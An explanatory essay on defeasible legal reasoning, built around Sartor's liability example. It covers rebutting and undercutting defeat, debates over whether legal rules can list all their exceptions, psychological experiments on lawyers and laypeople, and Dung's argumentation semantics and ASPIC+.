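# Defeasible legal reasoning and how well machines reproduce it

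## What makes a legal conclusion defeasible

In defeasible legal reasoning, conclusions drawn from rules and facts hold on the information so far, but further information can overturn them. A driver who goes through a city centre at 70 kilometres an hour, where the limit is 50, owes a fine. If the driver was taking a badly injured passenger to hospital, however, the driver may well not have to pay, despite having broken a limit that is still 50. The conclusion that the driver owes a fine is defeasible, and so are the argument and the rule behind it, which support a result unless further information defeats it. Lawyers reason like this every day. Logicians and computer scientists have built formal systems that compute such conclusions, and researchers now test whether language models, the programs behind chatbots, reach the same ones.

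### One case, four verdicts

The example from here on is a small liability case from *Defeasibility in the law*, by the legal theorist Giovanni Sartor (2018). Sartor builds the case one fact at a time, using a simplified version of Italian civil law. In the formulas, ⇒ means "then presumably" and ¬ means "not". Lacking capacity means, roughly, being unable to understand or control what one is doing.

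- D1: a person who culpably damages another is liable. CulpablyDamages(x, y) ⇒ Liable(x)
- D2: a person who lacked capacity is not liable. Incapable(x) ⇒ ¬Liable(x)
- D3: if the incapacity was the person's own fault, D2 does not apply. IncapableByFault(x) ⇒ ¬D2(x)
- D4: if the incapacity comes from a chronic condition, such as alcoholism or drug addiction, D2 does apply. IncapableByChronicCondition(x) ⇒ D2(x)

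D2 prevails over D1. A legislature or a court adds D4 to the law later, and D4 is stronger than D3.

| Added | New argument | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| P1: John culpably damages Tom's car | A, from D1: John is liable | Liable |
| P2: John lacked capacity at the time | B, from D2: John is not liable | Not liable |
| P3: the incapacity was John's own fault, because he had taken illegal drugs | C, from D3: D2 does not apply to John | Liable |
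| D4, and P4: John's incapacity comes from a chronic addiction | G, from D4: D2 does apply to John | Not liable |

Each row keeps the facts and rules of the rows before it. In the last row, John still damaged the car through his own fault, and D1 is still good law. John's incapacity is an exception, a circumstance that stops a rule from giving its usual result while the rule stays in force. D3 then makes an exception to that exception.

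The first three verdicts come from one fixed set of rules applied to more and more facts, whereas the fourth, in the last row, also needs a change in the law. Sartor points out that with only D1, D2 and D3 in force, no fact about John could have defeated argument C. Argument A was vulnerable from the start, because D2 was already in force. It still justified the verdict in the first row, since nobody had yet established the fact that would make D2 apply.

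### Why a new fact can remove a conclusion

Logicians call ordinary deduction "monotonic" and reasoning of this kind "nonmonotonic". Let Cn(S) be the set of all conclusions that an inference method draws from a set of premises S. The method is monotonic if, whenever S₁ ⊆ S₂ (every premise in S₁ is also in S₂), Cn(S₁) ⊆ Cn(S₂), so adding premises never removes a conclusion. It is nonmonotonic if this fails for even one pair of sets, as it does in the liability case. Let S₁ contain D1, D2, D3 and P1, and let S₂ contain the same premises plus P2. "John is liable" belongs to Cn(S₁) but not to Cn(S₂).

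In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the American philosopher John Pollock distinguishes defeasible arguments from deductive ones by whether a person can reject the conclusion without rejecting a premise. A deductive argument doesn't allow this. For example, if all dogs are mammals and Fido is a dog, then Fido is a mammal. That conclusion still follows from these premises whatever else one learns about Fido, such as that he is old or that he bites. Someone who discovers that Fido is a robot and wants to deny that he is a mammal must also deny either that he is a dog or that all dogs are mammals.

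The definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* help explain why. A deductive conclusion is true in every possible situation in which the premises are true. A new premise can only rule out some of those situations, so it cannot introduce a counterexample. A defeasible conclusion has to be true only in the most normal of those situations, and a new premise can rule out exactly those. Normally, a person who culpably damages another has full capacity, and D1 gives the answer. P2 rules out that case, and in the most normal situations that remain, D2 excuses John.

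A strict rule has no exceptions, so one must accept its conclusion whenever its conditions hold. If D1 and D2 were strict rules, John would be both liable and not liable by the second row, and the only way to avoid the contradiction would be to repeal or rewrite one of them. If they are defeasible, both can be kept. Sartor takes a general form for defeasible rules from the philosopher John Horty: "given P, conclude Q unless there is information to the contrary". An inference of this form depends on what is missing from the premises as well as on what is in them.

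Most new facts, such as the car's color, change nothing, and even a fact that changes the verdict does not destroy the earlier argument. Pollock, in *OSCAR*, an account of his reasoning program of that name, observed that building arguments is itself monotonic, meaning that a reasoner with more premises can still build every argument it could build before. In the second row of the table, argument A is still available from the same premises, but it is no longer enough to settle the matter.

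### How one argument defeats another

John's lawyer could start by attacking the premises of argument A. If somebody else smashed the car, or if John did it through no fault of his own, P1 is false and A fails. This kind of attack has little to do with defeasibility, because it succeeds only by showing that a premise was false, and it works just as well against a deductive argument.

A rebutting attack is an argument for the opposite conclusion. Argument B rebuts argument A without challenging P1 or D1. But A also counts against B, so neither argument prevails so far. Pollock and Gillies give an everyday example in *Belief Revision and Epistemology*. Someone in a windowless room hears from one reliable friend that it is raining, and from another, equally reliable, that it is not. With nothing else to go on, it is rational to believe neither.

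The tie between A and B is broken by a priority, a ranking that determines which of two conflicting rules or arguments prevails. D2 ranks above D1, so B defeats A and A does not defeat B. Lawyers commonly rank later law over earlier law, specific rules over general ones, and higher authorities over lower ones. Wording can also be a clue. Sartor notes that a rule with a negative conclusion, such as D2, usually overrides an earlier rule with the matching positive conclusion. All of these grounds are open to argument, so a dispute about John's liability can become a dispute about which rule ranks higher.

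Argument C is instead an undercutting attack, an argument that a rule does not apply in this case rather than an argument for the opposite conclusion. D3 only removes John's excuse. If we drop P1 and suppose that John took the drugs and lost capacity but harmed nobody, argument C still holds, but John is not liable. If we replaced D3 with the rebutting rule "if one's incapacity is one's own fault, one is liable", John would be liable even though he harmed nobody.

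Pollock (1994), in *Justification and Defeat*, made the same point with the example of a coloured light. If an object looks red, that is a good defeasible reason to think it is red. Once the observer notices red lights shining on the object, and knows that such lights can make things look red when they are not, its looking red is no longer a good reason to think it is red. But the observer has no new reason to think it is some other colour, since, as Pollock and Gillies remark, red things look red in red light too.

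Prakken and Horty's *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument* traces the modern study of defeat to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in the late 1940s, and the distinction between rebutting and undercutting to a 1970 paper by Pollock. A similar distinction appeared independently in computer science in 1979, in Scott Fahlman's networks of linked concepts, but formal theories soon dropped it because they were simpler without it. Prakken and Horty credit Pollock's insistence with bringing it back, and they cite legal reasoning as an example of where it has remained vital. Pollock also held that rebutting and undercutting are enough to describe every relation of defeat. He supported this claim piecemeal, by reconstructing large blocks of reasoning with only these two tools.

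Sartor and Pollock differ on how strong an undercutting attack must be to succeed. For Sartor it always succeeds, because argument B offers no reason against argument C, so their strengths need not be compared. In Pollock's later systems, as Prakken and Horty describe them, an attacker of either kind had to be at least as strong as its target. A weak reason to doubt the lighting would not be enough to discredit a very clear view of a red object.

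The fourth row of the table contains another rebuttal, this time about whether a rule applies. The conclusion of argument G is that D2 applies to John, and the conclusion of argument C is that it does not. The example has to rank D4 above D3 because, without a ranking, C and G would block each other and nobody could say whether John still had an excuse.

Once C defeats B, argument A stands again. This is reinstatement, the return of a defeated argument after its attacker is defeated. Tom's lawyer needs no new argument for liability in the third row, because D1 and P1 support liability there as they do in the first. In the fourth row, reinstatement helps the other side. Evaluating a chain like this starts with the argument that nothing defeats, which here is G. G defeats C, so B stands again and A falls. Some webs of arguments have no such starting point, and a later section explains how to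 determine which arguments stand in those.

### Why reasoners cannot wait for all the facts

Pollock thought that no reasoner with limited powers could avoid such reversals of a verdict by waiting until the facts were complete. As Sartor reports the argument, such a reasoner must form beliefs from partial perceptual input, because it cannot wait for a complete representation of its surroundings. It must also be able to take an unlimited set of further inputs into account, which seems to rule out settling on any of those beliefs. Pollock claimed that only defeasible reasoning meets both requirements, because it lets the reasoner adopt a belief on a little evidence and retract it when later evidence conflicts with it.

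Reasoners usually have very little evidence, a condition Pollock called "pervasive ignorance". Someone who wants to adopt a kitten, for example, knows almost nothing about nearly all the kittens in the world, but still manages to choose one. What a reasoner does know also goes out of date. In *Perceiving and Reasoning about a Changing World*, Pollock compared perception to snapshots taken at scattered places and times, from which the reasoner has to infer a coherent picture of a changing world.

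Judges are in much the same position, except that they also have to reach a decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a judge must rule on an incomplete set of facts, the ones that the two parties present as relevant. If a judge refused to hold John liable, in the first row of the table, until someone had ruled out incapacity, self-defence, necessity and every other conceivable excuse, the same standard would mean hardly ever holding anyone liable.

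Probability theory is the obvious alternative to defeasible reasoning when information is partial. Suppose a car carrying John and Mary ran Tom over, and nobody is sure who was driving. A probabilistic reasoner can assign 40 per cent to John and 60 per cent to Mary, and so has no conflicting beliefs to resolve. Sartor has three objections to using this as the general method for law. First, there is often no sensible way to get the numbers. Second, it makes little sense to assign a probability to a legal rule, unless one is predicting what a court will do. Third, people are bad at calculating with probabilities but fairly good at adopting a hypothesis, building on it and dropping it when it fails.

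The second objection looks the strongest for cases like John's. The question in the second row is whether D2 prevails over D1, and a judge cannot answer "with probability 0.8" in a ruling. The third objection is weaker, at least for machines, and Sartor grants that computer programs handle large networks of probabilities faster and more accurately than a normal person. Sartor also accepts that statistics can decide particular issues of fact, for instance those involving scientific evidence.

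Some experimental evidence suggests that people treat legal rules as defeasible. In experiments by the psychologists Gazzo Castañeda and Knauff, which Sartor summarises, participants read a rule that anyone who kills a person should be punished for manslaughter, and then read that Bert had killed a person. Most concluded that Bert should be punished, but withdrew the conclusion when they learned that a psychological disorder had left him unable to control his actions. Lawyers were better than laypeople at withdrawing the conclusion when the law recognised the exception, which Sartor attributes to their more precise knowledge of the exceptions.

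### Terms for the machines

Asking whether a machine can do the same requires a few terms from computing. A language model is a neural network (a large mathematical function with adjustable numerical settings) that developers train to predict text. Given a question, it generates an answer piece by piece. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to work through intermediate steps before it answers. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to score models. The liability case could be one item, with "liable, not liable, liable, not liable" as the answer key. A solver is a program that computes exactly what follows from formally written rules.

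Someone has to translate a statute's ordinary wording into a solver's notation before the solver can use it. A small example by South (2006) does this for Pollock's red light. The first rule lets the solver infer an object's colour from how it looks, and the second blocks that inference when light of that colour falls on the object. The facts are that a ball looks red, a frisbee looks green and a red light is on the ball. The red light undercuts the argument that the ball is red but does not affect the argument that the frisbee is green.

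## Where exceptions come from, and whether rules could list them all

In John's case, D2 and D3 were in the law from the start and D4 came later. Real legal systems gain exceptions in both ways, and judges also find some in a statute's purpose or in principles not stated in it. Some legal theorists think lawyers should write every exception into the rule it limits and then reason by plain deduction. Whether that is possible depends partly on where the exceptions come from.

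### Exceptions that legislatures write down

Sartor lists three ways to provide that self-defence and necessity excuse a person who causes damage:

- An "unless" clause: one is liable for damage one voluntarily causes, unless one acts in self-defence or necessity.
- A separate provision: one sentence makes people liable for damage they voluntarily cause, and another says that they are not liable if they act in self-defence or necessity.
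- A presumption: one is liable if one voluntarily causes damage and does not act in self-defence or necessity, and the law presumes that one did not.

The practical effect is the same. Evidence that a person voluntarily caused damage is normally enough to argue that they are liable, but evidence of self-defence defeats that argument.

Under Italian product law, a producer is liable when its product harms a consumer, unless someone shows that the producer was not at fault. If Tom's motorbike fails to stop and he is hurt, he doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. But evidence that the bike had no manufacturing or design defects supports the conclusion that the manufacturer was not at fault, in which case the rule no longer makes the manufacturer liable.

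Exceptions set out in separate provisions can apply to many rules at once. Gazzo Castañeda and Knauff (2015) explain in *Defeasible reasoning with legal conditionals* that the German Penal Code defines offences such as manslaughter and theft in its Special Part. Its General Part contains the circumstances that rule out punishment for almost any of them, so the section on manslaughter does not mention self-defence.

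### Exceptions that judges add

Under American common law, which judges make through their decisions, either side could long end a job with no fixed term at any time and for any reason. This is called employment "at will". In *Monge v. Beebe Rubber Co* (1974), the Supreme Court of New Hampshire added an exception. Olga Monge, a factory worker, testified that her foreman turned hostile after she refused to go out with him, and that she eventually lost her job as a result. The court held that an employer who dismisses an at-will worker out of bad faith, malice or retaliation breaches the employment contract. It upheld the jury's finding of malice but ordered a new trial unless Monge accepted $1,416.20 in lost wages instead of the $2,500 the jury had awarded.

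The dissenting judge, Grimes, objected that not a single case supported so broad a rule. This suggests that even a careful lawyer could not have listed the exceptions to employment at will in 1968, when the company hired Monge. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, the state court narrowed the exception in 1980 to employees dismissed for doing what public policy would encourage, or for refusing to do what it would condemn.

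Judges had made the rule they limited in *Monge*, but in *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889) a New York court limited a statute. Francis Palmer had left most of his estate to his grandson Elmer, who at sixteen poisoned him to stop him from changing the will. The will was valid, and the majority conceded that the statutes, read literally, gave Elmer the property, but it ruled against him on two grounds.

One ground was the statute's purpose. The judges asked what the legislators would have said about such a case, and found it inconceivable that they meant to reward the murderer. The opinion cites a Bologna law that severely punished anyone who drew blood in the streets but did not apply to a barber who opened a vein there. The other ground was a group of common-law maxims, including one that nobody may acquire property by his own crime. If the purpose argument is right, the statute never covered Elmer,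 and the court only stated its limits more exactly. The maxims instead override the statute without changing its meaning, much as D2 overrides D1.

Judge Gray, dissenting, replied that the legislature had already dealt with exceptions. The statute listed the ways to revoke or alter a will, which did not include murder by the heir, and said that nobody could do it "otherwise". Gray admitted that Elmer's victim would presumably have changed the will had he known of the plan, but thought this irrelevant, because an intention to revoke a will does not revoke it. Most American courts at first sided with Gray, according to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Riggs v. Palmer*, which cites William Meyer. They worried about judges taking over the legislature's job.

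### Hart's "unless"

Hart gave this feature of law its name in a 1949 paper, "The Ascription of Responsibility and Rights". Students of English law learn that a contract requires certain things, such as an offer and an acceptance. They must also learn what can defeat a claim that a contract exists even when all of these are present, including coercion and the concealment of facts. Hart concluded that concepts like contract or trespass usually cannot be defined by necessary and sufficient conditions alone, and that a definition must add "unless" and a list of exceptions. According to Atienza's *Defeasibility and Balancing*, Hart found no ordinary English word for this and borrowed "defeasible" from property law, where it describes an interest that ends if certain events happen but otherwise remains intact.

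Hart's paper also made a bolder claim, that in everyday speech people who say "he did it" are mainly ascribing responsibility, as a judge does, and not describing what happened. The philosophers Peter Geach and George Pitcher attacked this claim in 1960. Geach pointed out that people can use the same words after "if" without ascribing anything. Someone who says "If John smashed the car, Tom will need a lift" is not holding John responsible. Pitcher objected that people do countless harmless things for which no question of responsibility arises. Hart accepted the criticism and did not reprint the paper.

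Hart later abandoned the paper, but its idea of defeasibility survived. Atienza thinks Hart's reasons for doing so had nothing to do with defeasibility, and Loui (1995), in *Hart's Critics on Defeasible Concepts and Ascriptivism*, reports that readers have uniformly found defeasibility the most agreeable part of the paper.

Even so, the example of contract is not enough to support Hart's conclusion. If the list of defences is finite, one can define a contract as an offer and an acceptance without coercion, concealment or any of the other defences on the list. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that an accurate statement of a rule would include its exceptions in this way. *Legal Positivism and the Defeasibility of Legal Norms* (Strahovnik, 2018) quotes him as seeing "no reason in theory" why one could not add them all, however clumsy the result. To answer Dworkin, Hart's defenders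 have to show either that nobody could ever complete the list or that an exception is more than a condition left out of the rule.

### The proposal to write every exception in

The Argentine legal theorists Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin proposed in 1971 that legislators and scholars should do for law what Euclid did for geometry. They would state it as a consistent set of axioms, from which a court could deduce the rights and duties of the parties. Alchourrón later described how to treat exceptions. The argument that this would remove defeasibility from the law needs four premises:

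1. One can describe every exception in words.
2. A rule "if φ, then ψ" with an exception χ means the same as "if φ and not χ, then ψ".
3. Scholars can repeat this step until no exception remains outside the rule.
4. A court will have a full enough description of each case to apply the finished rules by deduction.

Much of the literature rejects the idea that the list could be complete. Bruno Celano, one of the theorists Strahovnik discusses, argues that completing it would require a list of every property that might ever turn out to be relevant, which no one could draw up. Richard Tur makes the point by contrasting two forms of rule. "If A, then B, unless x, y or z" is only a longer strict rule, because one can move x, y and z into the conditions. "If A, then B, unless there is an overriding reason to the contrary" is not strict, because it doesn't specify the exceptions that one would have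 to move.

Alchourrón's "dispositional" view accounts for exceptions that nobody has stated yet. As Atienza describes it, a circumstance is an implicit exception from the day of enactment if the legislator, on considering it, would have made it an exception. The majority in *Riggs* asked almost the same question about Elmer. Every rule then has a definite set of exceptions, but nobody can know the full content of any rule. Ferrer Beltrán and Ratti report in *Legal Defeasibility* that Riccardo Caracciolo, another contributor to their collection, rejects the view because of its radically sceptical consequences for interpretation.

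In Juliano Maranhão's version, which avoids this problem, the law at any moment is a set of strict rules, and a judge who recognises a new exception replaces them with a more refined set. On this view, *Monge* changed the law rather than uncovering something hidden in it. This seems the best way to defend the proposal, and it fits D4 well, because D4 was a change in the law. But deduction then explains only how a court applies the rules it has, and the hard part of *Monge* was getting from the old rule to the new one.

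### John's case, rewritten

But suppose the list is complete. With D1, D2 and D3 in force, the rewriting turns John's case into two strict rules. Here → means "then, without exception", ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or".

- R1: CulpablyDamages(x, y) ∧ (¬Incapable(x) ∨ IncapableByFault(x)) → Liable(x)
- R2: Incapable(x) ∧ ¬IncapableByFault(x) → ¬Liable(x)

When D4 arrives, both rules have to change:

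- R1*: CulpablyDamages(x, y) ∧ (¬Incapable(x) ∨ (IncapableByFault(x) ∧ ¬IncapableByChronicCondition(x))) → Liable(x)
- R2*: Incapable(x) ∧ (¬IncapableByFault(x) ∨ IncapableByChronicCondition(x)) → ¬Liable(x)

If the court knows whether each of the four facts is true, these rules give the same verdicts as the original ones. They even handle the earlier variation in which John takes the drugs but harms nobody. R1 doesn't make him liable, because he did no damage, and R2 doesn't excuse him, because the incapacity was his own fault. The two rules don't need to be ranked, because they never apply to the same case.

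The results differ when the court knows only what the parties have established so far.

| Facts established | Verdict from the defeasible rules | What follows from the rewritten rules |
|---|---|---|
| P1: damage | Liable | Nothing |
| P1 and P2: incapacity | Not liable | Nothing |
| P1, P2 and P3: own fault | Liable | Liable |
| P1 to P4: chronic addiction, with D4 in force | Not liable | Not liable |

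Deduction yields no conclusion in the first row because R1 requires either that John had capacity or that his incapacity was his own fault, and nobody has established either. It yields none in the second because R2 requires proof that the incapacity was not his fault. Deduction matches defeasible reasoning in the third row only because the rules then in force had no further exception to rule out. If D4 had already been law, nothing would have followed there either until somebody settled whether John had a chronic condition. Sartor's warning that rewriting the rules would remove the law's provisional outcomes therefore holds for half of this small example.

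A supporter of the proposal could presume that John had capacity until someone shows otherwise. That restores the first verdict, but the presumption is also defeasible. The reasoner adopts it without evidence and drops it on learning P2, so the rewriting has only moved the defeasible step from the rule to the finding of facts.

The rewritten rules also lose the reasons for the verdicts. R1* mentions fault and chronic conditions side by side, so a reader can't tell that fault matters only because it cancels an excuse, or that anyone ranked D4 above D3. Sartor argues that later judges need this information to reconsider such choices. His example is European data protection law, where consent is the general rule, many exceptions allow processing without it, and some cases require more than consent. Each exception has its own rationale, which lawyers use to decide how far the exception extends.

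Sartor also objects that the rules would become much more complex. A code with 100 offences and ten general excuses would need 1,000 extra conditions if drafters copied every excuse into every offence. This objection is weaker, because drafters could define "excused" once and add "and not excused" to each offence. Sartor accepts rewriting for a small set of norms, where the aim is to work out a precise answer for every case in advance.

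### Relying on exceptions that nobody has ruled out

Jorge Rodríguez sees the open list of exceptions as a problem for defenders of defeasibility. He argues that if a rule applies only when none of an unspecifiable set of defeaters is present, anyone using it would have to check every member of a list that nobody can write, which makes inference from such rules difficult or even impossible. Rafael Hernández Marín goes further and dismisses defeasibility as an obscure notion with no logical basis.

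Holton (2010), in *The Exception Proves the Rule*, describes a similar problem for Hart, who wrote in 1961 that a rule ending in "unless" is still a rule. Hart's example was a promise to visit a friend, which one may break to look after somebody dangerously ill. If the "unless" clause lists every exception, it contradicts Hart's claim that nobody can list them all, but if it only says "unless there is reason not to", the rule is trivial.

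Holton's way out is an extra premise called "That's it". It says that no further true rule and facts supersede the ones in the argument. In Holton's first definition, one argument supersedes another if it includes all the facts of the other and more, and its rule gives an incompatible verdict. Holton develops the idea for moral principles before turning to law, but it fits John's case:

1. John culpably damaged Tom's car.
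2. If a person culpably damages another, and That's it, the person is liable.
3. That's it.
4. So John is liable.

This is a valid deduction, and it needs no list of exceptions. When John's incapacity comes to light, the third line turns out to be false. But establishing that line would require the search that Rodríguez thinks impossible. In practice, people assume the line is true and give it up when an exception appears, so they are still reasoning defeasibly.

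Luís Duarte d'Almeida answers that courts don't have to establish any such thing. His paper *A Proof-Based Account of Legal Exceptions* (2012) reconstructs Hart's early views as an account of judicial decisions, which he develops in the book *Allowing for Exceptions*. If one considers only what is true, capacity and damage look alike, since John's liability depends on both. They differ when one considers what has been proved. Any fact X may be proved or not proved, and so may not-X. To hold John liable, a court needs proof of the damage, but it doesn't need proof that he had capacity, only the absence of proof that he lacked it. An exception, on this account, is a fact whose absence nobody has to prove. A later section covers which party has to prove the exception itself.

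This explains the failure in the first row of the table. The rewriting treats "not χ" as one more fact to establish, but the court needs only "χ is not proved". A strict rule could even refer to the state of the evidence, holding the defendant liable if the damage is proved and incapacity is not. If the list of exceptions is closed, such a rule gives Alchourrón and Bulygin much of what they wanted at the moment of judgment. It also answers Rodríguez's objection in court, where the judge checks only the exceptions that the evidence supports. The objection still has some force outside court, for someone who wants to know whether she really is liable and not just how a trial would end.

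### Whether all law has to be defeasible

Sartor holds that defeasibility is essential to legal reasoning, because legal concepts cover such varied cases that any general description of them needs exceptions. Frederick Schauer, also summarised by Ferrer Beltrán and Ratti, thinks defeasibility depends on whether a legal system lets the people who apply a rule adapt it on the spot to avoid an absurd or otherwise unacceptable result. Some systems allow this and others may not, so he considers defeasibility "a characteristic of how some decision-making system will choose to treat its rules" rather than a property of the rules themselves.

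Early responses to *Riggs* support Schauer, since courts with much the same legal background disagreed about whether they had this power. Scholars also disagree about what courts generally do. Tur describes common-law courts that treat their norms as defeasible, while Jonathan Nash argues that American courts mostly do not.

Much of the disagreement with Sartor disappears once we separate applying exceptions from creating them. Judge Gray refused to create an exception, but under the statute he relied on, nobody may revoke a will "except in the cases hereinafter mentioned". A judge who applies that statute and concludes that a will stands must still withdraw the conclusion on learning that the testator revoked the will by one of the listed methods. A legal system could therefore forbid its judges to add any exception and still need defeasible reasoning to apply the existing ones. Schauer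 is probably right that a legal system need not give judges the power to add exceptions. Sartor's claim is more convincing for reasoning with existing exceptions, at least wherever courts must decide on incomplete facts.

### How lawyers and laypeople treat exceptions

In most of Gazzo Castañeda and Knauff's problems, as in the earlier manslaughter example, participants read a rule that mentioned no exceptions. They also read about an offence and one further circumstance, then decided whether to punish the offender. The "lawyers" were mostly advanced law students, with some graduates.

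In the first experiment, 22 lawyers and 26 laypeople judged 48 such problems about manslaughter, arson, bodily injury and theft. When the circumstance was irrelevant, such as a fondness for train travel, both groups decided against punishment less than 2 per cent of the time. When German law can treat the circumstance as an excuse, lawyers decided against punishment in 51 per cent of cases and laypeople in 36 per cent. Some of these excuses leave the decision to the judge's discretion, which may explain why the lawyers' figure was not higher. Both groups rarely decided against punishment when the circumstance might arouse sympathy but had no legal force, for example when the victim had raped the offender's wife years before.

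The second experiment paired the same excuses (psychological disorder, unavoidable ignorance of the law, and coercion) with offences that provoke different amounts of moral outrage, from child sexual abuse to illegal gambling. The participants were 21 lawyers and 40 laypeople, and half of the laypeople were told to follow their own sense of justice instead of the law. The table shows how often each group decided against punishment when there was a valid excuse.

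| Moral outrage at the offence | Lawyers | Laypeople following the law | Laypeople following their own sense of justice |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 64% | 28% | 24% |
| Medium | 80% | 56% | 60% |
| Low | 74% | 57% | 64% |

Laypeople accepted an excuse for gambling and rejected the same excuse for child abuse, so they can't simply have failed to recognise it as an excuse. Telling them to follow the law did not significantly change their answers. The lawyers' answers did not differ significantly between high-outrage and low-outrage offences, though with 21 people the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The outrage ratings came from a separate sample, and Gazzo Castañeda and Knauff concede that the severity of the offences may explain part of the result.

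In a third experiment, 20 lawyers and 20 laypeople had to come up with circumstances themselves for six offences. The two groups listed similar numbers of aggravating circumstances, averaging 4.4 for lawyers and 3.6 for laypeople. For circumstances that rule out punishment, lawyers averaged 4.6 and laypeople only 1.6. This may be the best practical argument for writing exceptions into rules, since people without legal training are unlikely to think of them unprompted. But the second experiment suggests that a list might not be enough, because laypeople often punished the worst offences even when they were told of the excuse.

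## Working out which arguments stand

In John's case, we can find the verdict by starting with the argument that nothing defeats and working back from it. This method fails if every argument has a defeater. If D4 did not rank above D3, for example, C and G would defeat each other, leaving no undefeated argument to start from. The usual way to handle such cases comes from the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung, who defined which arguments stand in any dispute.

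### Arguments as points, defeats as arrows

In *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, Dung (1995) reduced a dispute to an argumentation framework, which is a set of arguments and a record of which ones attack which. It can be drawn as a graph with a point for each argument and an arrow for each attack. The graph contains nothing about premises, conclusions or rules. In *Computational Argumentation*, Prakken (2025) calls the arrows "defeats" because the graph should leave out attacks too weak to succeed.

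The simplest definition, that an argument stands if and only if no standing argument defeats it, gives the right answer for A, B and C, but Prakken shows that it fails in two other kinds of case. If two arguments defeat each other, the definition allows either one to stand without settling which. If an argument defeats itself, the definition leads to a contradiction. Prakken's example is Hendrik, a Dutch monk. Dutch monks tend to tell the truth, so Hendrik presumably does too, but he says that he is a liar, so he is not truthful. If this argument stands, it defeats itself and so does not stand. If it does not stand, no standing argument defeats it, so it stands.

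Dung's theory avoids both problems by evaluating whole sets of arguments. It needs three definitions:

- A set is conflict-free if no member defeats another member or itself.
- A set S defends an argument X if, for every argument that defeats X, some member of S defeats that argument.
- The characteristic function F takes a set S and returns all the arguments that S defends: F(S) = {X : S defends X}.

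Reinstatement is an example of defence. B defeats A, but C defeats B, so the set {C} defends A. The empty set, ∅, has no members that could defeat a defeater, so it defends only the arguments that have no defeaters.

### The grounded extension of John's case

The grounded extension is the smallest set S for which F(S) = S. If there are finitely many arguments, one can find it by applying F to the empty set, then to the result, and so on until nothing changes. In the third row of the liability table, C defeats B and B defeats A:

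1. F(∅) = {C}, because C is the only argument without a defeater.
2. F({C}) = {A, C}, because C defeats B, which is A's only defeater.
3. F({A, C}) = {A, C}, so the process ends.

A stands, and John is liable. In the fourth row, G joins the graph and defeats C:

1. F(∅) = {G}, because G is now the only argument without a defeater.
2. F({G}) = {B, G}, because G defeats C, which is B's only defeater.
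3. F({B, G}) = {B, G}. Neither B nor G defeats B, so the set does not defend A.

B stands, and John is not liable.

F is monotonic because a set defends every argument that its subsets defend, so the set of accepted arguments only grows from one step to the next. The verdict changes because G changes the graph, and the calculation has to start again from the empty set.

Prakken calls an argument justified if it belongs to the grounded extension, overruled if a justified argument defeats it, and defensible if it is neither. In the fourth row, B and G are justified and the other two are overruled. Without the ranking of D4 over D3, every argument has a defeater, so F(∅) = ∅ and all four are defensible. B is then what Prakken calls a "zombie argument" because it is not justified but still prevents A from being justified. A court that used only the grounded extension therefore could not say whether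 John is liable.

### Two experts who disagree

Sartor describes a dispute in which one expert testifies that smoking caused a patient's cancer and another testifies that it did not. If neither expert is more credible, the arguments based on their testimony defeat each other, and the grounded extension is empty.

Dung's theory also defines less cautious kinds of extension, which allow for each way of resolving the conflict. A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members. A preferred extension is an admissible set that is not part of any larger admissible set. A stable extension is a conflict-free set that defeats every argument outside it. For the two experts, {X} and {Y} are both preferred and stable. An argument counts as justified only if it belongs to every extension, so neither expert's argument is justified, the same result as under the grounded extension.

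The answers differ once other arguments depend on the dispute. Suppose the second expert blames asbestos instead. A third argument, Z, is that the patient's cancer was hereditary because a relative had the same cancer. X and Y are both strong enough to defeat Z. Z in turn defeats W, the argument that the patient's children need no genetic test because most cancers are not inherited. The grounded extension is still empty because all four arguments have defeaters, but Z is defeated and W stands whichever expert one believes.

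| Dispute | Grounded extension | Preferred extensions | Stable extensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | ∅ | {X} and {Y} | {X} and {Y} |
| X, Y, Z and W | ∅ | {X, W} and {Y, W} | {X, W} and {Y, W} |
| Three witnesses, each calling the next unreliable | ∅ | ∅ | None |
| John's case, fourth row | {B, G} | {B, G} | {B, G} |

Prakken does not think either treatment of W is wrong. They capture different senses of "justified", since the arguments that defend W are only defensible. If I were advising a court, I would add that W is safe to rely on only if at least one of the experts is right.

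If both experts could be wrong, the cancer might be hereditary after all, and the empty grounded extension is the safer answer.

The example of the three witnesses shows how preferred and stable extensions differ. If the first witness's argument stands, the second's falls, so the third's stands and the first's falls. No conflict-free set of arguments defeats every argument outside it, so there is no stable extension. A preferred extension always exists, though here the only one is empty. In a finite graph without loops, such as the one for John's case, all three definitions pick out the same single set.

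Which definition to use depends partly on what is at stake. Prakken argues that a judge deciding whether a suspect is guilty must accept only what is justified, whereas a software agent with two conflicting goals does better to pursue one than to achieve neither. When experts leave a question of fact undecided, a court applies the burden of proof, which a later section covers.

### Building the arguments

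Dung's definitions apply only once somebody has drawn the graph. ASPIC+, which grew out of a European research project that ran from 2004 to 2007, generates the graph from premises and rules. Modgil and Prakken (2013), in *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, stress that it is a framework for specifying systems, so its users choose the contents. They supply:

- a knowledge base, made up of axioms, which nobody can attack, and ordinary premises, which are uncertain
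- strict rules, written with →, and defeasible rules, written with ⇒
- names for the defeasible rules, so that an argument can be about whether a rule applies
- a ranking of the arguments, often derived from rankings of the rules and premises.

In John's case, the knowledge base contains P1 to P4 as ordinary premises, and D1 to D4 are defeasible rules. The conclusions of D3 and D4 include the name of D2.

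The simplest argument is a single premise. Applying a rule to the conclusions of existing arguments produces a larger argument, which contains the existing ones as sub-arguments. Argument B, for example, applies D2 to the premise P2. If P2 came from a doctor's testimony instead of the knowledge base, B would have an extra step that John's opponent could attack.

ASPIC+ includes rebutting, undercutting and undermining attacks. An undermining attack contradicts an ordinary premise, for example with evidence that somebody else smashed the car. A rebutting attack can target the conclusion of any defeasible step, even one in the middle of an argument.

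Nobody can attack the conclusion of a strict rule directly. If that conclusion is false, something earlier in the argument must be false too, and that is what an opponent should attack.

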